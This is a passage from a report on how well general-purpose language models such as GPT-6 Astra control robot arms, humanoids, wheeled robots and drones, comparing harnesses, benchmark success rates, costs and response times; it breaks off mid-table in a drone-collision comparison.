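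Checking every movement used nearly three times as many tokens as checking four at a time and gave no better results. When Astra worked alone, a fixed sequence of four movements used few tokens but was less successful, since the model could not react to what happened between movements. Letting Astra choose the sequence length used fewer tokens and was more successful than giving one position at a time.

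In the settings with demonstrations, Astra studied successful examples before the test and prepared notes, reference motions and helper programs for each task. This preparation improved performance the most, but it was also the most expensive. The best setting cost about $19 per attempt, compared with a little over $1 when Astra worked alone and chose the length of each sequence. Dividing by the success rates gives roughly $36 and $6 per successful attempt. These figures apply to tasks with suitable demonstrations, which a robot in a new home or factory may not have.

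### Changing one part of the harness at a time

Results from different research groups are hard to compare because each group changes several parts of the harness at once. *JustRUA* (Wang, Dang et al., 2026) tested the parts separately, using GPT-6 Astra without a VLA on 111 attempts covering all 42 RoboDojo tasks. Scores run from 0 to 100 and include partial credit.

The score was 29.7 with the benchmark's official harness, which keeps only the images from the last two observations. Switching to Codex, OpenAI's software for running coding agents, and keeping every image raised the score to 34.7. Berman and colleagues found that most of their models did about as well at kitchen tasks after losing most of the earlier history, so how much a long history helps seems to depend on the model and the task.

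Stopping each movement after at most 0.8 seconds raised the score again, to 38.0. The conventional motion planner sometimes produced a bad path that swept the arm across the table, and under the official harness the model received no new observations until the movement was over. The time limit allowed the model to correct the arm much sooner. The score on tasks that require precision rose from 9.4 to 25.0.

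Wang and colleagues then compared several kinds of command under this time limit. A second model, GPT-6.1 Sol, counted dropped objects and collisions in videos of 42 of the attempts.

| Command | Score | Success rate (%) | Dropped objects | Arm hit an object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute gripper position | 38.0 | 31.0 | 26 | 7 |
| Movement relative to the current position | 33.9 | 27.1 | 30 | 20 |
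| Named operation | 34.6 | 29.2 | 35 | 12 |
| Up to four movements at a time | 42.0 | 30.8 | 27 | 1 |

The higher score for several movements at a time came mostly from six attempts that had previously reached the limit of 100 model decisions. Without the change in those six, the score would have been 39.4.

Relative movements did worse than absolute positions here, whereas directions and distances did slightly better in the October comparison. Wang and colleagues suggest that relative commands were harder because all the other coordinates in their harness used the room's frame of reference, so the model had to do an extra subtraction before each movement. Chance may also explain part of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues ran each setting only once, and they estimate that a score from 111 attempts has a standard deviation of 2.6 points. The October results differed by only 2.5 percentage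 points.

Better information about the scene mattered more than the command format. Adding gripper sensor readings and a depth image estimated from each colour image together raised the score from 38.0 to 42.4. The estimated depth was off by tens of centimetres, but it ordered surfaces correctly by distance, and the gripper closed on nothing 16 times instead of 41.

In the last step, the researchers let the model run its own code and removed the limit on the number of decisions. The score rose to 50.3. Of the 132 programs the model ran in 42 attempts, 123 calculated geometry, for example by combining the same point from two camera images. The model used such calculations to place three tubes in a rack, after failing with the depth images alone. An attempt with the final harness cost about $12.50, versus about $5 for the version that scored 38.0.

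### When named skills help

In the comparison above, named operations did no better than plain gripper positions. But when Fu and colleagues asked 12 models, the newest from late 2025, to write programs for seven simulated tasks, success rose as the functions available to the programs became more specialised. At the lowest level, a program had to combine separate functions for steps such as finding objects and calculating joint angles. At higher levels, a single function did several of these steps.

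These studies used very different skills. The functions in CaP-X contained working solutions to parts of the task, so the model had less to calculate. The named operations in *JustRUA* used the same movement command as before, added no new way to see or grasp, and still required the model to supply the coordinates. With these operations, the model moved the cameras for a better view 211 times instead of 59, but it also dropped more objects.

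The age and size of the model probably matter too. In *Neuro-Symbolic Control with Large Language Models for Language-Guided Spatial Tasks*, Ali, Saglain and colleagues (2025) used small models that can run on a local computer. The models had to move a red marker to the left of, to the right of, above or below a blue one on a flat surface. They either gave coordinates or only named the relation, in which case a small neural network calculated the movement. On average, the second method raised the success rate by 10 to 48 percentage points, depending on the relation, and needed at least 70% fewer steps.

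This task takes only a single subtraction to find the right movement, and each result comes from only 20 attempts. For "right of", the neural network succeeded in 70% of attempts when it received the correct relation directly, but in 85% when a language model named the relation. The language model can't have improved on a correct answer, so the difference is probably due to chance. The test does support the narrower conclusion that a weak language model benefits from handing over arithmetic it does badly.

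A skill can also fail because it doesn't fit the object. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) reports a small test on a real two-armed robot by Toloka, a company that sells AI datasets. GPT-6 Astra first wrote a conventional program that detected objects, built a 3D model of the scene and planned the arm's path. The program put the right object in the right container in 30% of 20 scenes. The program usually identified the object but almost always failed on clamps and other unusual shapes, because the code had to anticipate every case. When Astra steered the arm itself, it succeeded in 90% of the same scenes, at about $5 per attempt.

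On an easier test with one object and one container, the program succeeded in 60% of scenes. Astra succeeded in only 25% when it chose predefined motions from text descriptions. The text may have left out details that the model needed, so this isn't clear evidence against named skills. Toloka ran and reported the experiment itself and used only 20 scenes, but the gap between 90% and 30% is unlikely to be due to chance.

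Toloka's program had to work for every scene as written, so the result does not show that programs in general are a poor way to control robots. When Fu and colleagues let models revise their programs after seeing the results, Gemini 3 Pro did about as well with basic functions as with specialised ones. Written descriptions of what had changed in the scene improved performance, while adding the camera images directly made it worse.

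Their full system also used a library of functions from earlier successful programs and combined several proposed programs at each step. On four of the seven tasks, it performed as well as or better than programs written by robotics researchers. The system had an advantage because it could observe the robot and try again during a task, while the human programs ran only once. The human programs succeeded in 88.5% of attempts on average.

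Fu and colleagues argue that researchers should judge models mainly on basic functions, because specialised ones can hide weak reasoning. That makes sense for measuring what a model can do, but someone who needs a robot to put cups on a shelf has good reason to use the specialised function, provided it works on their cups.

### What a score measures

A success rate applies to a combination of model, harness, controller and robot, even when a report names only the model. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 15.6% of attempts on RoboDojo in the October comparison, 22.5% with the official harness, 26% in the Galbot Team's test, and 43.3% with the final version of *JustRUA*. Each time, it commanded gripper positions without a VLA or demonstrations. Differences in task selection explain some of the spread, but the final *JustRUA* harness could also keep more images, show estimated depth and run code.

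Results also vary when Astra works with a VLA. Astra and π0.5 together reached 48% on RoboDojo in the Galbot Team's test and at most 25.8% in the October comparison without demonstrations. The two teams used different tasks and different rules for reviewing the VLA's proposals. Neither result shows how Astra would do with another VLA, or with the same one on unfamiliar tasks.

Even a setting inside the controller can change the score. In a scripted walking test that did not use Astra, the Galbot Team increased a simulated humanoid's stepping rate from 1.2 to 1.8 cycles a second without changing the commanded speed. The average score rose from 706 to 747. The team also found that the robot walked at about 1.48 m/s when commanded to walk at 1.25 m/s. If a language model used this command to move the robot 5 m in four seconds, the robot would overshoot by almost a metre, even though the model's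 calculation was correct.

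## Results on robot arms, humanoids and cars

By late 2026, the best general-purpose models could pick up and place ordinary rigid objects on real robots in most attempts, but they failed almost every time at pushing a plug into a socket or loading a dishwasher. On many other tasks, success depended on how long the model was allowed to keep trying and whether it had seen examples of the task beforehand.

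### Twelve simulated benchmarks

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports the widest set of results for GPT-6 Astra, which was tested on twelve simulated benchmarks in October 2026. The researchers made two allowances.

The first was the preparation described earlier, in which Astra studied recordings of successful attempts and wrote notes and helper programs for each task. On some benchmarks, it worked from notes made during practice instead. The researchers then froze this material and started every test in a fresh session. They argue that the preparation makes the comparison fairer, because specialised robot models train on the same recordings.

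Astra could also take up to ten times as many steps as each benchmark normally allows. The extra steps continue the same attempt, so anything the robot has spilled or dropped stays where it is.

| Benchmark (success rate, %) | Task | Best earlier result | Astra, normal steps | Astra, up to ten times the steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-PRO | One arm, altered scenes and instructions | 92.6 | 98.3 | 99.3 |
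| LIBERO-Long++ | One arm, cluttered scenes | 82.0 | 97.5 | 100.0 |
| LIBERO-Ultra-Long | One arm, long chains of steps | 44.0 | 82.2 | 98.9 |
| RoboDojo | Two arms, 42 varied tasks | 31.4 | 27.6 | 81.9 |
| RoboLab | Moving, sorting and stacking objects | 42.9 | 57.1 | 69.2 |
| SIMPLE | Humanoid picking up objects | 92.5 | 96.3 | 98.8 |
| DexJoCo | Robot hands using tools | 40.3 | 78.2 | 87.3 |
| Bench2Dex | Two robot hands working together | 25.5 | 25.6 | 61.5 |
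| BEHAVIOR | Long household chores | 14.8 | 37.0 | not tested |
| VLN-CE RxR | Following a described route indoors | 76.5 | 82.0 | 90.0 |
| VLN-CE R2R | Following a described route indoors | 81.3 | 80.0 | 88.0 |
| LHPR-VLN | Reaching several places in order | 5.3 | 21.1 | 28.9 |

Under the normal step limit, which all the earlier results used, Astra did better than those results on nine benchmarks, about the same on Bench2Dex, and slightly worse on RoboDojo and R2R. GPT-6 Astra also set the earlier records on LIBERO-PRO and R2R, running in other harnesses. Astra attempted RoboLab without studying any recordings, because RoboLab has none.

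Some of these percentages are based on few attempts. On Bench2Dex, Astra had three attempts at each task, while the specialised model whose score it matched had 50.

### What the recordings add

SIMPLE gives the clearest measure of how much the recordings help, because Astra attempted the same tasks with and without them. On four tasks with 120 attempts in total, Astra succeeded 70.8% of the time without recordings and 90.8% with them, both at the normal step limit. Psi-0, a specialised humanoid model, scored 90.0%.

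The recordings also made Astra's movements more direct. Among the attempts that succeeded both with and without them, the average number of steps fell from 377 to 210, and the average time from 47 minutes to 31. However, Astra used more than twice as many tokens, and preparing for each task took another 90 minutes.

Extra steps can make up for not having studied recordings. When Astra was allowed up to ten times the normal number of steps, it succeeded on 79 of the 80 SIMPLE attempts that had complete results in every setting, both with and without having studied recordings.

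Astra adapted the recorded motions to each new scene. When loading balls into a box in a Bench2Dex task, it corrected for a work surface 4 to 5 cm higher or lower than the one in the recordings. The benefit shrinks as tasks differ more from those in the recordings, as the RoboDojo results show.

### RoboDojo and the value of extra steps

RoboDojo, the benchmark used in several of the interface comparisons above, has 18 real tasks and 42 simulated ones, which fall into five groups. Astra received images from a head camera and two wrist cameras, but no depth images or object positions. It studied ten recordings per task in four of the groups. The fifth group, the "open" tasks, has no recordings, so Astra studied those from the other groups instead.

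| Group (success rate, %) | Examples | Normal steps | Up to ten times the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | Stack bowls, hang mugs | 28.3 | 75.0 |
| Precision | Insert tubes, plug in a charger | 15.0 | 87.5 |
| Long sequences | Organise a table, fill an egg holder | 20.0 | 90.0 |
| Memory | Repeat a sorting sequence | 70.0 | 96.7 |
| Open | Solve an equation, stack blocks as described | 15.0 | 67.5 |
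| All 42 tasks | | 27.6 | 81.9 |

Astra's 27.6% with demonstrations differs from the 29.67% reported earlier because it weights the 42 tasks equally, rather than the five groups. Both figures come from the same attempts. Zhou and colleagues got a similar result, 26.9%, with their own harness and demonstrations.

The normal step limits allow between 8 and 76 seconds of robot motion, depending on the task, which is tight for a model that works by trial and correction. With more steps, Astra completed about three quarters of the attempts it had not finished within the limits, and precision tasks improved most. A gripper that misses a hole by a few millimetres can back off and try again if nothing has broken or fallen.

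Extra steps did not help when a mistake was permanent. The success rate for pouring liquid into a cup stayed at 60%. In one attempt, the cup tipped over early on. Astra stood it up and resumed pouring, but could not recover the spilled liquid. Astra also undid its own work in another task. After putting away a laptop and hanging up a pair of headphones, it went back to adjust one earcup and pulled the headphones off their stand.

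The average RoboDojo attempt took 55 minutes of computing at the normal limit and more than three and a half hours with the extension, while the simulator waited. Tokens cost about $12 per attempt at the normal limit and $39 with the extension.

Performance on long navigation tasks improved little. On LHPR-VLN, Astra reached 63% of the individual destinations with extra steps but completed only 29% of the full sequences. If Astra stops in the wrong place and reports that it has arrived, the benchmark moves on to the next destination, and the robot cannot go back to the one it missed.

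### Real robots without demonstrations

In the same researchers' tests on real robots, Astra had no demonstrations, because someone who gives a robot a new task usually has none. Most robots had a time limit, normally 60 minutes, instead of the step limit.

| Task | Robot | Successful trials |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up and placing rigid objects | Several robots combined | 17 of 18 |
| Folding cloth | Franka 3 arm | 2 of 4 |
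| Folding clothes | PiPER arm | 3 of 3 |
| Inserting a plug | Three single arms combined | 0 of 11 |
| Grasping a bottle | Tianji M6S with robot hands | 1 of 3 |
| Finding a washing machine and pressing a button | Galaxea R1 Pro, on wheels | 2 of 2 |
| Collecting flowers in a basket | Galaxea R1 Pro, on wheels | 0 of 2 |
| Navigation and search | AgileX Tracer, on wheels | 9 of 23 |
| Walking to a table and stopping | Unitree G1 humanoid | 3 of 3 |

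The folding results are hard to compare because each operator decided what counted as folded. On the PiPER arm, cloth counted as folded if it ended up smaller and layered, even with wrinkles and uneven edges. A two-armed robot succeeded in all 14 of its reported runs, which included folding a T-shirt and building a pyramid of towel rolls. The researchers present those runs as demonstrations of what Astra can do, so the runs do not give a success rate.

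With the Tianji robot's hands, Astra failed to grasp a toy in all three trials when it wrote the grasping code itself, but succeeded in all three when it used a person's grasp scripts.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether one demonstration of a similar task helped GPT-6 Astra control a real two-armed robot. They ran five trials per task in each condition. The model succeeded in 10 of 25 trials without the demonstration and in 20 of 25 with it.

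Astra moved a small block to a plate in every trial, with or without a demonstration, so the gain came entirely from the harder tasks. One was to grasp a mango that lay beside a peach and was too long for the gripper to hold lengthwise. Astra failed all five times without a demonstration and succeeded three times with one. Another task was to empty a cup into a drawer. Astra poured the objects out in all five trials with a demonstration, but without one it sometimes kept reaching into the cup for objects the gripper could not get at.

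RoboCurve published tests of GPT-6 Astra on robotic manipulation in September and reported a similar gap between loose and exact placement. The model put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a puzzle piece into its slot in 2 of 20.

### Contact

Astra's success at plugging in a charger depended heavily on the conditions. It succeeded in all five attempts in the RoboDojo simulation when it had recordings and extra steps, but on real arms, without either, it never got a plug into a socket.

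A failed push in a simulator only uses up some steps, but a real arm that presses too hard triggers a protective stop, which usually ends the trial. Two of the three plug attempts on the PiPER arm ended this way, and the Franka 3 stopped when its gripper touched the table while folding thin cloth. Hardware can also overheat in long runs, as the flower-collecting robot did both times.

Zhou and colleagues tested how much a sense of touch would help in five simulated tasks, with 20 trials each. With camera images alone, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 14% of trials. Adding pictures from touch sensors raised this to 30%, and adding the measured forces as text instead raised it to 50%. In a task inserting an HDMI connector, Astra interpreted a rise in force as a sign that the connector was blocked, and corrected its position before pushing again. Half of the trials still failed, so missing force information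 explains only part of the difficulty.

Rotation also causes failures. In Zhou and colleagues' test of turning and aligning familiar objects, such as standing a book upright in a narrow slot, Astra succeeded in 4 of 36 scenes without demonstrations and in half with them. One real-world attempt to insert a block into a cup failed because Astra had turned the wrist to its limit while holding the block, leaving no room for the next rotation it needed.

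### Visibility

A robot's cameras may not show the place where a task succeeds or fails. In the plug trials on the PiPER arm, the pins and socket were hard to see, and the arm could not easily reach positions with a better view.

Putting a flower in a vase posed the same problem, because the gripper held the stem from above and its wrist camera could not see the vase's opening. On a single arm, Astra never saw the opening and dropped the flower beside the vase. On a robot with two arms, it pointed the free arm's wrist camera at the opening and then inserted the flower.

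Robots that learn from demonstrations would seldom learn to move a camera for a better view, because a person operating a robot by remote control usually watches the scene directly and has no reason to move one. The comparison rests on very few attempts, but it shows that Astra can do this as part of a task when the hardware allows it.

### Time

On the Unitree G1 humanoid, Astra took a median of about 25 seconds to respond to each request. It picked up a plush toy and dropped it back on the table in two of three trials, and both successes took more than an hour.

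Slow responses matter more when the surroundings change. The researchers built a simulated flat in which time passes while the model thinks, and asked Astra to do household tasks there without demonstrations. While cooking an egg, Astra correctly decided to turn off the burner once the egg had set. The decision took 8 seconds, and the burner stayed on for about 90 seconds after the egg had set, by which time the egg had charred.

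In another run, Astra opened the refrigerator to put milk away, then started carrying fruit and left the door open for almost eight minutes. It also pushed a tap handle it should have turned, while the sink overflowed. The researchers chose these episodes as illustrations and give no success rate for the flat. A benchmark that checked only the final state would have missed the open refrigerator, because the door was closed by the end.

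### Wheeled robots and cars

The AgileX Tracer, which completed 9 of 23 navigation trials, relied almost entirely on a forward-facing camera. It had no map or collision detection, and it estimated its position from the speeds it had commanded. Astra chose three points at a time for it to drive through. The robot lost track of its heading and sometimes of having already reached the goal area, and it almost never planned a way out after a collision. When told to pass a chair on the left, Astra sometimes checked the side so often that it made no progress. These results therefore reflect the robot's limited sensing and software as well as the model.

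There is much less evidence from full-sized cars. In one test, one of four general-purpose models steered a real Toyota Corolla through a course of cones. A cone course has no traffic or pedestrians, so passing it is weak evidence that a model can drive on a road.

Response time is a more serious limit for a car than for an arm. The fastest responses that Berman and colleagues measured in July took about 5 seconds, and a car at 10 km/h travels about 14 m in that time. A model that slow could choose a route, but a faster system would have to steer and brake between its decisions.

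### A humanoid in November

On 25 November, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) introduced AA-Robotics-Sim, a broader humanoid test of newer models. It consists of ten household and light industrial tasks for a simulated Unitree G1. Each model gets five practice runs per task and may keep only the notes and code it writes. It then attempts each task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. Scores run from 0 to 100 and include partial credit.

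| Model | Score | Fully successful runs out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 71.0 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.5 | 43 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 53.7 | 41 |

Every model tested got the robot to walk to its goal in every navigation run without moving a package. GPT-6.2 Astra also had perfect scores for playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus, and fitting a part onto a cart that arrives on a conveyor.

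The dishwasher task asks for a single dish in the rack, and models achieved this in 5 of 90 runs across all models tested. In the laundry task, no run ended with even one item in the washing machine. GPT-6.2 Astra's overall score of 71.0 therefore combines tasks it can do every time with tasks it can hardly do at all, which makes it a poor guide to how well the model would load a dishwasher.

The conveyor result is better than the failures with real plugs would suggest. Practice may have helped, and a simulated part may fit more easily than a metal plug in a tight socket. Artificial Analysis had started testing models on physical robot arms a month earlier. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* lists that work, along with RoboCurve's, among evaluations that found gaps in reliability and runs that were long and expensive.

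### Gains since September

Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines results from many robot benchmarks into one rating per system. The difference between two ratings gives the odds that one system will outscore the other on the same benchmark:

odds = 10^(difference / 400)

GPT-6.2 Astra had a rating of 2,051 in late November. The specialised model π0, which led the index in October 2024, has about 1,250. Every 400 points of lead multiplies the odds by 10, so the odds in Astra's favour are roughly 100 to 1.

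The leading system's odds of beating π0 doubled about every five months for two years, and have doubled about every five weeks since September. Most of the recent rise came from two releases, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which together added 281 points in eight days.

These odds measure which system wins a comparison, not how often a robot finishes its task. A system that completes 10% of tasks on a benchmark outscores one that completes 5%, but both are unreliable. Playground also gives a more direct measure, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time. On five benchmarks that it has followed since January 2025, this share rose from 17% to 25% in a year, then to 43% in the next three months.

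Language models perform much worse on real robots. On the hardest tasks in RoboDojo's real-robot benchmark, the top model completes one in ten, at about 30 minutes and $115 in tokens per completed task. Playground projects that if progress continues for a year at the pace since September, the model will complete nine in ten, at about 3 minutes and $12 each. The saving would come entirely from fewer failures, because each attempt already costs about $12 and the $115 includes roughly nine failed attempts for each success.

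At the slower pace of the past two years, the model would finish only about a quarter of these tasks. Three months with two unusually large jumps are a weak basis for choosing the faster projection.

### Will general models replace specialised ones?

Playground's ranking supports the view that they will. General-purpose language models rank first and second, ahead of every model built specifically for robots. The specialised models are still improving at the slower two-year pace. A general model can also control a new machine without new training, as GPT-6 Astra did on eight real robots.

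The main argument for specialised models is their speed. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra took about ten times as long as trained models on several simulated benchmarks, and averaged 28 minutes per attempt on RoboDojo. They also found that it succeeded less often on a humanoid with robot hands, in 19% of attempts compared with 60.5% for the best trained model. They suggest that a model trained on demonstrations from this robot learns finger and hand movements that Astra has to work out by reasoning.

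On DexJoCo, by contrast, Astra scored 78.2% with robot hands, while the specialised π0.5 scored 40.3%. Astra had demonstrations in both studies, so access to them cannot explain the difference between the results. But for DexJoCo it could use 100 recordings per task and write its own control programs before the test. The two benchmarks also differ in their tasks and in the trained models they include, so neither result settles whether general models can control robot hands.

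General and specialised models may also be converging. Models that write better code usually control robots better, but GPT-6.2 Astra's rating is 382 points higher than its coding scores predict, and Claude Fable 5.2's is 190 points higher. Playground believes that AI companies have begun training their general models specifically for robot use, although it says public results cannot confirm the cause. If so, part of the leading general models' advantage comes from the kind of specialised training they appear to replace.

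For now, a specialised model suits a fast movement that a robot repeats all day and for which demonstrations exist. A general model is more useful for varied tasks where a delay of several minutes and a failed attempt are acceptable. The earlier tests in which Astra supervised a specialised model suggest that many robots will use both.

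## Results on drones

In tests from the second half of 2026, the strongest general-purpose models usually recognised what a drone should fly to. But they often stopped in the wrong place, lost track of the drone's movement, or answered too slowly to keep up with a moving target. The best model completed about a third of the missions in one simulated test and about two thirds of the simpler flights in another.

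### What flight adds

A drone has six degrees of freedom, three for its position and three for its orientation. Most small drones have four rotors, which is too few to control all six independently. Such a drone has to tilt forward to fly forward and tilt back to brake.

Momentum carries a drone on after it stops accelerating. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *KinoUAV*, a simulated test of drone navigation, calculate acceleration from the control force *F*, the mass *m* and the speed *v*. For straight and level flight, their equation is:

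*a* = *F* / *m* − *k*₁*v* − *k*₂*v*²

The last two terms represent air resistance. With their constants of 0.2 and 0.01, a drone coasting at 2 m/s loses only about 0.4 m/s in the first second. The equation leaves out wind. If air resistance depends on the drone's speed relative to the air, a 3 m/s breeze would accelerate a hovering drone at about 0.7 m/s² and, without a correction, move it a third of a metre in the first second.

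A drone that hovers while waiting for the model's output uses up its battery and needs a good estimate of its position. GPS rarely works indoors, and estimates from cameras and motion sensors drift over time.

The drone also has to carry any onboard computer. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured a small model with 2 billion parameters. The model needed about 10.5 GB of memory, which fits on a computer light enough to fly, and produced about two actions a second on a data-centre chip. Larger models have to run elsewhere, and the radio link adds a delay. *UAV-Flow++* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran its model on a ground station. Its software measured the delay and compensated by aiming the drone at waypoints further along the planned path.

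### Destinations, waypoints and stability

To fly somewhere, a system has to choose a destination, choose waypoints, and keep the aircraft stable between them. None of the tests below requires a general-purpose model to stabilise the drone.

*SkySim* (Shibu, Saleh and colleagues, 2026) let the model choose only destinations. In *KinoUAV*, the model chooses the next waypoint, up to 10 m away. A small separate network then chooses an acceleration every second, and a conventional flight controller carries it out. Park and colleagues had the model choose one short movement at a time, as did *Zero-Shot Mission-Level Evaluation for Aerial MLLM Agents* (Navaratnarajah, Kim and colleagues, 2026). This amounts to choosing waypoints without planning the whole route in advance.

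The personal project page *drone bench* predicts that simple conventional controllers will continue to fly most drones, but that AI will increasingly write those controllers.

### Missions from a single instruction

Navaratnarajah and colleagues published their benchmark, MissionBench, in July 2026. Each mission starts with one instruction, such as reading a car's licence plate or dropping a package next to a tent. The full set has 120 missions in five simulated environments. In the main comparison, 22 models each attempted 30 of these missions three times.

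At each step, the model receives up to three recent images and a list of its past actions. It can move the drone forward, backward, left, right, up or down, or turn it to either side. It also chooses how far to move, up to a quarter of the distance between the starting point and the correct final position. The maximum turn is three degrees for each metre of that limit. If the correct final position is 12 m from the starting point, for example, the drone can move up to 3 m or turn up to 9 degrees in one step. The model has 20 steps, or 50 for a patrol, and must declare when it has finished.

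Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest success rate, 34.8%, followed by Gemini Robotics 1.6 with 32.2% and Gemma 4 31B, an open model, with 26.7%. The other 19 models reached at most 10%, including Claude Opus 4.6 with 3.3% and GPT-5.4 with 2.0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate had a standard deviation of 13.5 points between runs, so its lead over Gemini Robotics 1.6 could be due to chance.

Three people who flew the drone with a keyboard succeeded in 84.4% of attempts. Two others, who had to use the same images and commands as the models, succeeded in 70.0%. The awkward controls therefore explain only a small part of the gap between models and people.

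| Type of mission (success rate, %) | Missions | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People, same controls as models | People, keyboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting, such as reading a sign | 17 | 48.0 | 88.9 | 92.1 |
| Inspection, such as viewing a burning ship | 7 | 19.0 | 46.2 | 71.4 |
| Manipulation, such as landing or dropping a package | 3 | 0 | 60.0 | 66.7 |
| Patrol, such as following a road | 3 | 33.3 | 16.7 | 88.9 |
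| All | 30 | 34.8 | 70.0 | 84.4 |

The scoring rules affect these results. A correct report counts as a success wherever the drone ends up. But in an inspection, the drone must finish within 5 m and 15 degrees of the position a human pilot chose, so an equally clear view from the other side of the ship counts as a failure. The figures for manipulation and patrol come from only three missions each.

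Navaratnarajah and colleagues used simple rules to sort the failures of two models.

| Type of failure (%) | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Drifting or circling until the steps ran out | 36.6 | 6.7 |
| Reaching the target but not completing the task | 15.9 | 28.9 |
| Ending at the wrong position or angle | 8.5 | 24.4 |
| Declaring success too early | 7.3 | 14.4 |
| Colliding at least three times | 7.3 | 8.9 |

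The two models failed in different ways, although the percentages add up to less than 100. GPT-5.4 often never settled on the target. Gemini 3 Flash more often got close and then misidentified the object, stopped at a poor viewpoint or left out the last step.

Poor vision explains only part of this. When the models had to draw a box around the target in the first image, the accuracy of their boxes had a correlation of 0.46 with their progress on missions, which accounts for about a fifth of the variation in progress. Claude Opus 4.6 estimated distances best, with a typical error of about 11 m, but rarely completed a mission.

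Success also did not guarantee safe flight. Gemini 3.1 Pro collided with something in 4.3% of its steps, more than most of the other models. It used about nine steps in a typical 20-step mission. If its collisions were spread evenly and independently, about a third of those flights would include at least one. The collisions probably cluster, which would make the share smaller. The simulator lets the drone continue after a collision that might destroy a real one.

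MissionBench limits the number of steps but not the time, so it does not penalize slow answers. It has no moving obstacles or sensor noise, and its results do not include GPT-6 or Claude 5 models.

### Knowing how the drone has moved

A model that flies a drone around a landmark may not correctly identify how the drone has been moving. *Self in Space* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, July 2026) tested this with SIS-Bench, a set of 4,856 multiple-choice questions about 1,646 real drone videos. Some questions are about the surroundings, such as which landmark appeared first. Others are about what the drone did, in what order, and what it should do next.

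Gemini 3 Flash scored 71.6% overall, the highest of 26 models, compared with 91.7% for people and 25% for guessing. It scored 83.7% on questions about the surroundings and 58.6% on questions about the drone's own movement. GPT-5.4 had a similar gap, with 80.6% and 58.6%. On questions about which movement the drone had made in a particular part of a video, Gemini 3 Flash scored 42.4% and people scored 94.1%.

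*UAV-DualCog* (2026), a related benchmark, points out that SIS-Bench does not pair questions about the drone with questions about its surroundings for the same situation. Some of the gap could come from differences between the questions. But people did well on both kinds, so the questions about movement are not unusually hard for them.

Zou and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, on questions about drone videos. Its overall score rose from 53.6% to 66.4%. Adding optical flow, a calculation of how each part of the picture shifts between frames, raised it to 69.1%. Training alone raised the score for recognising the drone's current movement from 37.9% to 88.0%, and optical flow added almost nothing. Neither helped the model choose a path, and its score on that task stayed close to chance.

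A real drone's motion sensors measure much of what these questions cover, and a harness can pass the measurements to the model as text. A compass reading helped every model that steered the walking robot described earlier, so similar readings may also help models control drones.

### Moving targets and slow answers

Park and colleagues made their test, DroneCATS, sensitive to time. The model can fly towards a point in the image, turn, pause to think, or signal that it has arrived. To fly, it gives the point and a distance in metres. Outdoors, the controller moves the drone at most 3 m before the next image.

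The target starts either in view or behind the drone, and either stands still or moves. A flight succeeds if the model declares arrival within 5 m of the target outdoors, or 2.5 m indoors, while the target is in view. The table shows results from 160 simulated flights per model, with extended reasoning set to the lowest available level. The second-to-last column counts every flight that came close enough, even if the model did not declare arrival.

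| Model (success rate, %) | Still, visible | Still, behind | Moving, visible | Moving, behind | Average | Came close enough | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 87.5 | 67.5 | 55.0 | 47.5 | 64.4 | 72.5 | 3.5 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 2 | 62.5 | 47.5 | 70.0 | 50.0 | 57.5 | 65.0 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5 | 55.0 | 37.5 | 62.5 | 65.0 | 55.0 | 71.2 | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.5 | 47.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 46.2 | 51.2 | 2.9 |
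| Qwen3.5-9B | 32.5 | 15.0 | 32.5 | 5.0 | 21.2 | 63.1 | 1.4 |
| Cosmos3-Edge-2B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 26.2 | 0.6 |
| Cosmos3-Edge-2B after training | 35.0 | 35.0 | 27.5 | 27.5 | 31.2 | 32.5 | 0.6 |

Gemini 3.7 Flash did best on stationary targets, but two models that answer faster did better on moving ones. The outdoor targets move at only 0.3 m/s. If a model takes 3.5 seconds to answer and the drone then flies 3 m in 2.5 seconds, the drone averages 0.5 m/s and closes on the target at 0.2 m/s. If the model answers in 1.4 seconds, the drone averages about 0.77 m/s and closes on the target more than twice as fast.

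Small models had a different problem: they often failed to declare arrival. Qwen3.5-9B came close enough to the target in 63.1% of flights, almost as often as Gemini Robotics-ER 2, but usually did not declare arrival. The 2-billion-parameter Cosmos3-Edge never declared arrival at the right moment until Park and colleagues trained it on examples made from public photographs with depth measurements. After training, it reached the target only slightly more often, but almost always declared arrival when it did.

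The scoring is generous in that a false declaration of arrival does not end the flight, so the model can still succeed with a later one. A drone that drops a package when it declares arrival could not correct the mistake this way.

The researchers then flew a DJI Tello, a small consumer drone, in two indoor rooms. Each model made 20 flights, and the drone had to get within 1.5 m of the target. Gemini 3.7 Flash succeeded in nine of ten flights to stationary targets and none of ten to moving ones. The trained Cosmos3-Edge succeeded in six of ten flights to stationary targets and five of ten to moving ones. Cosmos3-Edge led overall by two flights, 55% to 45%, but the difference on moving targets is much clearer. Park and colleagues attribute that difference to delays in the video and command links, which add to the model's response time.

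### Collisions before and after training

*KinoUAV*, from October 2026, reports how often the drone hits something, which DroneCATS does not. The drone receives a rough direction and distance, such as "front-left 50 m", until it nears the target. It then gets a description of the target and has to find it with its cameras. It succeeds if it ends within 6 m of the target.

The researchers retrained two earlier navigation systems, TravelUAV and AerialVLA, on their own data and compared them with the general-purpose model Qwen3-VL-8B. Each test had 1,000 flights.

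| System (%) | Success, familiar maps | Collisions, familiar maps | Success, new map | Collisions, new map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TravelUAV | 20.1 | 16.9 | 12.7 | 24.5 |
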